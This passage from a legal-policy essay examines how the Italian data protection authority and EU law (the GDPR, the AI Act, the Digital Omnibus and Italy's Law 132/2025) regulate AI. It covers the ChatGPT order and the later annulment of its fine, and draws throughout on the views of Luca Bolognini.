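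Bolognini's only known statements on scraping, in the 2025 guide he wrote with three colleagues, describe the Garante's work and do not argue for either consent or legitimate interest as the legal basis for training. His 2018 distinction does not settle the question, because a developer who copies text for a chatbot isn't trying to compile a file on anyone or assign people to categories, but a user can ask the finished chatbot to do either.

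Balboni and colleagues report that the Garante launched a survey on 22 November 2023 to find out how websites protect personal data against scraping for AI. The official notice, Garante Privacy's *Avviso di indagine conoscitiva in materia di «webscraping»* (2024), dates the formal decision to 21 December. The survey covered public and private organisations that leave personal data openly accessible online and are either based in Italy or offer services there. The Garante also invited comments from trade associations, consumer groups and academics.

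It then issued guidance, Garante Privacy's *Web scraping ed intelligenza artificiale generativa* (2024). The document is dated 20 May 2024, though the guide gives 7 June. It is for organisations that run websites, not for the AI developers that scrape them. Balboni and colleagues list four of its suggestions: put some pages behind registration, ban scraping in the terms of service, watch for unusual traffic, and take measures against bots, such as using a robots.txt file, which lists pages they should not visit. None is compulsory, and each organisation must decide what is appropriate given the cost and the available technology.

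The measures take little effort but are fairly weak. A scraper can ignore robots.txt, and a public body that must publish documents by law can't always put them behind a login. Balboni and colleagues are more interested in how well the measures match other laws, and they see data protection, copyright and AI law converging here. A ban on scraping in a website's terms can also reserve the site's rights under EU copyright law, and the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models relied on robots.txt too. The convergence is mostly technical, because the laws protect different people. A newspaper can license its articles for AI training, but it can't waive the data protection rights of the people named in them.

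### Where the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR

Lattanzi (2026), in *Protezione dei dati personali tra AI Act e Convenzione quadro*, finds that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both expressly preserve data protection law. An employer who uses software to rank job applicants must therefore comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the employer needs a legal basis for using the applicants' data and must follow Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions. Under the AI Act, the software's developer must test the training data and design the system for human oversight, and the employer must assign competent people to oversee it.

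The AI Act also borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which Bolognini attacked. Developers can sometimes argue that a hiring or credit tool is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, but not if the tool profiles people. Under Bolognini's narrower definition, a tool that scored each applicant separately, without using categories, might not count as profiling, so its developer could still make that argument. The act addresses his main fear more directly by banning systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to infer someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. It also bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

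Bolognini's known comments on the AI Act were again made jointly. In their 2025 guide, Balboni and colleagues assess the GDPR favourably, including Article 22, which Bolognini had found too weak in 2018. But a practical guide by four lawyers is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

Cappai (2025), in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, treats the overlap as an institutional problem. In his view, the GDPR still applies, but that does not settle which authority should enforce what. He looks for a division of powers that preserves the Garante's role as guardian of data protection. Even two good laws may not help the rejected job applicant if each authority thinks the case belongs to the other, or if they give the employer contradictory instructions.

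### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission put forward the Digital Omnibus, which consists of two proposals (Coraggio and Elezi, 2025). One would amend the GDPR and several other laws on data and cybersecurity, and the other would amend the AI Act.

For the chatbot company, the main change would be a new Article 88c in the GDPR, which would name legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing AI. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes this as a real gain because it would remove legal uncertainty and confirm that large-scale training does not always need consent. But it warns that other parts of the Omnibus could bring uncertainty back. The company would still have to weigh its interest against the woman's rights, so the article would change less than its supporters might hope.

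The Commission also wanted to make it easier to automate decisions about contracts, which would weaken the article that Bolognini already found too weak. Di Anselmo (2026), in *Il Digital Omnibus e le principali proposte di modifica al GDPR*, asks whether such changes simplify the law or gradually erode the right to data protection. In a May 2026 memo published by Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament, the Garante's president welcomed simpler rules on reporting data breaches but noted that the proposal would change the GDPR deeply.

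A leaked draft from the Council, which represents member governments, had already departed from some of the Commission's proposals, according to Centre for a Digital Society (2026). In March DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) reported that the definition of personal data would not change. The GDPR changes were still under negotiation in June 2026. The AI Act changes are expected to be adopted at the end of 2026 and to apply gradually from 2027, according to Mondaq's *Italy*.

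Bolognini does not seem to have commented on the Omnibus in his own name. The closest text is *Proposals for improving the Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 paper that draws partly on a public discussion the Istituto held in Rome the previous September. The paper calls the Commission's amendments "already bold" but proposes going further. It recommends that regulators assess how their decisions affect other rights, and that legitimate interest expressly extend to the exercise of "other rights and freedoms". It also recommends a more practical reading of data minimisation, so that developers can use the data they need to prevent bias. This last proposal is sensible, because a developer can hardly check whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it.

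The paper's most ambitious proposal is to replace the GDPR's aim of a "high level" of protection with an "adequate level". This might achieve less than the wording suggests, because in 2015 the Court of Justice interpreted "adequate" protection, in the rules on sending data abroad, to mean protection essentially equivalent to the EU's own. Data protection is also a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which an amendment to the GDPR can't change.

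## The Italian regulator's AI cases and Italy's AI law

The Garante was applying the GDPR to generative AI more than two years before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Its best-known case, against OpenAI over ChatGPT, began with an emergency order in March 2023. Three years later, a court in Rome annulled the resulting fine.

Bolognini's only known comments on the case are in the 2025 guide he wrote with Paolo Balboni, Davide Baldini and Nicolò Maria Salvi. He is not known to have commented individually on the order, the fine, the annulment, the Garante's other AI cases or Italy's AI law (Law 132/2025). His own views on the regulator date mainly from 2019, when he described the kind of people who should run it.

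### The ChatGPT order

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante opened an inquiry after press reports about the bug, according to its final decision in the case, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an emergency power to stop OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the board later ratified the order. The announcement, which appears in VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023), gave four grounds:

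- OpenAI did not tell people what it did with their data.
- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

The jurist Azzollini (2023) pointed out in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale* that the Garante provisionally limited the processing of data and OpenAI then withdrew ChatGPT, so strictly speaking the Garante did not block it. But a chatbot cannot answer someone without processing what they type, so OpenAI had no lawful way to keep serving people in Italy.

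OpenAI's executives met the Garante's board on 5 April. Over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The Garante announced in *ChatGPT* (2023) that it would suspend the order if OpenAI met most of its conditions by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let users and non-users object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. It also had to change its legal basis for training and run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

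ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks offline in Italy, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024).

### Was the order justified?

An Italian minister called the order "disproportionate", according to CS Hub's *Italy bans ChatGPT over data privacy concerns*. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, the law professors Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023) questioned its proportionality and effectiveness and the lack of European coordination. The legal scholar Vincenzo Zeno-Zencovich, however, argued that Italy was leading the way for the rest of Europe, according to Decode39's *Why Italy’s ChatGPT ban might be replicated across Europe*.

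The complaint about coordination is fair as a matter of policy, but its legal basis is weak because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at the time, so there was no lead authority for the Garante to defer to. European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the order, but none of them followed Italy in stopping the service.

It is harder to say whether the ban was proportionate. OpenAI met the main conditions within weeks, so a deadline backed by the threat of a ban might have achieved as much without cutting anyone off. However, OpenAI had offered ChatGPT in Italy for four months without meeting them, and it acted quickly only after the order. The ban was also easy to get around. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days after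 the ban and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks increased.

Some defenders combined two of the Garante's grounds into a stronger argument. They argued that a company that trains on millions of people's data and then produces falsehoods about them cannot claim that its legitimate interest outweighs their rights. This would have made the violation serious enough to justify emergency action. But every language model makes some false statements about people, so the argument would prevent any developer of these models from relying on legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board later accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest if they meet its conditions.

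In their guide, Balboni and colleagues write that the case shows the GDPR's "potential to regulate specific aspects of generative AI" and the Garante's "willingness to lead the way". Their view is closer to that of the order's defenders than to that of its critics, but the four lawyers don't say whether the Garante should have stopped the service before giving OpenAI a deadline. Bolognini's 2019 warning about rigid readings of the GDPR concerned big data in general and came four years before the order, so it doesn't show that he opposed the order.

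### The fine and its annulment

The Garante notified OpenAI of formal charges on 26 January 2024. It decided the case on 2 November and published the decision on 20 December, as Chiara (2025) reports. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

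Accounts differ slightly on what the fine was for. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists five violations: OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to the Garante, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had not given people enough information, had not checked ages, and had not run the 2023 campaign as ordered. Balboni and colleagues leave out the unreported breach and add ChatGPT's inaccurate answers about people. Chiara also lists inaccuracy as a violation. The Garante had sent Ireland the parts of the case it considered ongoing, and accuracy may have been among them.

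The file went to the Irish authority because OpenAI now had an establishment in Ireland, which made that authority the lead under the one-stop shop. The Irish authority recognised the establishment on 15 February 2024, and the Garante kept jurisdiction over the violations it considered complete before that date.

OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the whole decision, ruling that the Garante no longer had the power to make it. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the lead authority if a company sets up its main EU establishment before the first regulator reaches a final decision. Ireland became the lead authority in February 2024 and the Garante did not decide until November, so in her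 view the Garante should have handed over the entire case.

The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations. Colla replied that the opinion, by its own wording, "mainly" concerns such violations, which does not exclude completed ones. She also objected that a regulator would have to analyse the violation before knowing whether it had jurisdiction, and that two authorities could each end up with part of one case, as had happened here. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

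Her rule is clear and easy to apply, but it allows a company to change regulators after one has charged it. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* makes this objection, drawing on a critique by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga. The dates give only limited support to the suspicion that OpenAI used the rule this way. Irish recognition came less than three weeks after the Garante's charges, but OpenAI says it founded the Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order.

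Christakis and Monga also stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Having found that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, Colla did not need to rule on OpenAI's other objections. The Irish authority could therefore still investigate the same conduct. The judgment does not affect the 2023 order, which the Garante made when no other authority had priority. The Garante can challenge the judgment only before the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, and only on points of law.

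The annulment casts doubt on an assumption in the joint guide. Balboni and colleagues had written that Ireland would be responsible for "any further" infringements, which assumed that the Garante could keep handling the earlier ones. Their claim about the GDPR's potential holds up better because it never depended on the fine. The best evidence for it is that OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to training in April 2023.

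### Replika, DeepSeek and Clothoff

The Garante acted against another chatbot before its case against ChatGPT. In February 2023 it stopped Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, from using Italians' data. It cited the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, according to La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il Garante*. In 2025 it fined Replika's American developer, Luka, €5 million. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the European record after the Rome judgment as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", but this leaves out the fine on Luka.

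In January 2025 the Garante ordered the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. That October the Garante issued a similar order against a company in the British Virgin Islands that ran Clothoff, a service for creating fake nude images of real people.

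Cases like these two made Bolognini doubt in 2018 that Europe could enforce the GDPR abroad. The Garante can forbid such a company to use Italians' data, but it still has no power to block access to a site like Clothoff.

The Rome judgment makes this problem worse. A company can move its case to another country's regulator by opening a European headquarters there, as OpenAI did. The Garante has the clearest jurisdiction over companies that stay out of Europe, but it has little means of making them pay or obey.

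### What Law 132/2025 does

The AI Act leaves some choices to national governments, including which authorities enforce it. Italy made them in Law 132 of 23 September 2025, which also adds rules of its own. When the bill was before Parliament, Stanzione (2025) said that it promoted a "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI. He later told a parliamentary hearing that the law treats AI as an aid to human decisions and not a substitute for them, in Stanzione (2026), in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*. Its main rules include the following:

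- Judges must interpret the law, assess the evidence and decide cases themselves.
- Public offices may use AI to prepare decisions, but a human official remains responsible for them.
- Health services may not use AI to discriminate in access to care.
- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI.
- Anyone who harms a person by spreading a deepfake of them without consent can go to prison for one to five years.
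- Public and non-profit researchers may reuse health data, without names and other direct identifiers, to develop AI. They must notify the Garante, which has 30 days to stop them.

The rule for judges resembles Bolognini's rule of human law, and the rule for researchers allows some of the freedom to analyse data that he asked for in 2019. The law is less strict than the position in his 2018 book on public offices, because it lets an algorithm influence a decision as long as an official is responsible for the decision.

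The government has since added details in Decree 160/2026, which has applied since 30 September 2026. The decree presumes a causal link between a violation and the damage, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). In a case like Bolognini's insulin patient, the family could avoid having to produce some of the hardest technical evidence, but they would still have to show a violation. The decree also allows the police to identify people by biometric data in real time if a judicial authority approves.

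### The choice of AI authorities

Law 132 names two government agencies as Italy's AI authorities: AgID, responsible for digital government, and ACN, responsible for cybersecurity. The journalist Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* that in June 2026 the cabinet approved draft decrees giving the two agencies the central role in the system. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion of 14 July, describes the proposed division of work.

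| Authority | Role in the July 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| AgID | Designates and monitors the bodies that assess whether AI systems comply |
| ACN | Supervises the market, carries out inspections and registers high-risk systems |
| Bank of Italy, CONSOB and IVASS (banking, markets and insurance regulators) | Supervise high-risk systems in finance |
| Garante | Supervises high-risk systems in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes |

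Stanzione told the hearing that giving the Garante the general role as well would have simplified matters and reduced paperwork. He argued that data protection authorities already have experience with automated decisions based on personal data, which he considers the core of AI. Another argument for the Garante is its independence, since Parliament elects its board, whereas AgID and ACN answer to the government, which is a major user of AI.

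The case for the agencies is also reasonable. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and checking whether a medical device or factory software is safe and secure requires engineers more than privacy lawyers. Stanzione also weakened his case by complaining that the Garante suffers a "dramatic" mismatch between its small staff and its growing duties. The draft provided no new money, so a larger role might have made the mismatch worse.

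Even the Garante's limited role would fill part of the gap in public power that worried Bolognini in 2018. Under the draft, an independent regulator would supervise high-risk AI used for public safety and criminal investigations. Tax inspections would mostly remain outside that role, as would military AI. Stanzione slightly overstated the AI Act's requirement when he said Italy must give the Garante this job, since a state may choose another equally independent authority.

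The Garante approved the draft subject to four conditions. It wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own field, a reference to its existing procedure for fines, and a clear rule on whether the state is liable when the Garante itself assesses a system's compliance. It also wanted to take part in the "sandbox", where developers test AI under supervision, whenever a project uses personal data. This last condition is the strongest, because the AI Act already requires it.

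The draft would also ban employers from letting software alone decide whether to hire or dismiss someone. A person with "effective and autonomous" power would have to make the final decision, and the worker could demand an explanation that included AI's role. That wording is better than simply requiring human involvement, because a manager who must accept the software's recommendation has no autonomous power. The Garante suggested extending the ban to evaluations that significantly affect a worker's job. Otherwise, software could give an employee poor ratings for a year and leave a manager little choice about the dismissal.

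The government adopted the final text as Decree 179/2026 on 7 October, and it entered into force on 23 October, according to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*.

### Who should run the Garante

In his February 2019 interview with Diocesi di Cremona, Bolognini discussed Parliament's upcoming election of a new board for the Garante. He said the regulator would have a role of almost constitutional importance in a world of algorithms, since its authority derives from the EU treaties. It would therefore need expertise in the Internet of Things, AI and big data, and knowledge of the industries researching them. The Istituto was preparing a long document of ideas for Parliament and the new board.

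Parliament elected the board in July 2020, more than a year later than Bolognini had expected. The University of Padova's profile, *Italian Data Protection Authority*, describes Stanzione as a scholar of fundamental rights and Ginevra Cerrina Feroni as a lawyer who works on privacy and new technologies. It describes Agostino Ghiglia as a jurist and former member of parliament, and Guido Scorza as a lawyer and expert in technology law. Scorza came closest to what Bolognini wanted, but the profile doesn't mention any of the four having experience of building AI. They could still rely on technical staff, so the staff shortage affects the authority's expertise as well as its workload.

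When Scorza resigned in January 2026, Rome prosecutors were investigating all four members for alleged embezzlement and corruption after reports by the television programme *Report*, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy guarantor resigns Guido Scorza member of the authority*. Stanzione called the accusations "totally unfounded" (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Report case, Privacy Guarantor President Stanzione*).

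Senator Dario Parrini used the affair to propose that members be elected by at least three fifths of those entitled to vote, pointing out that each of the four had received the votes of fewer than 40%. This would make it harder for a governing majority to choose members alone, but it would not guarantee the knowledge Bolognini asked for, since parties can agree on a candidate who knows nothing about AI. Requiring proven experience with data or AI systems would meet Bolognini's demand more directly. Parliament could adopt such a requirement before the current board's term ends in July 2027.
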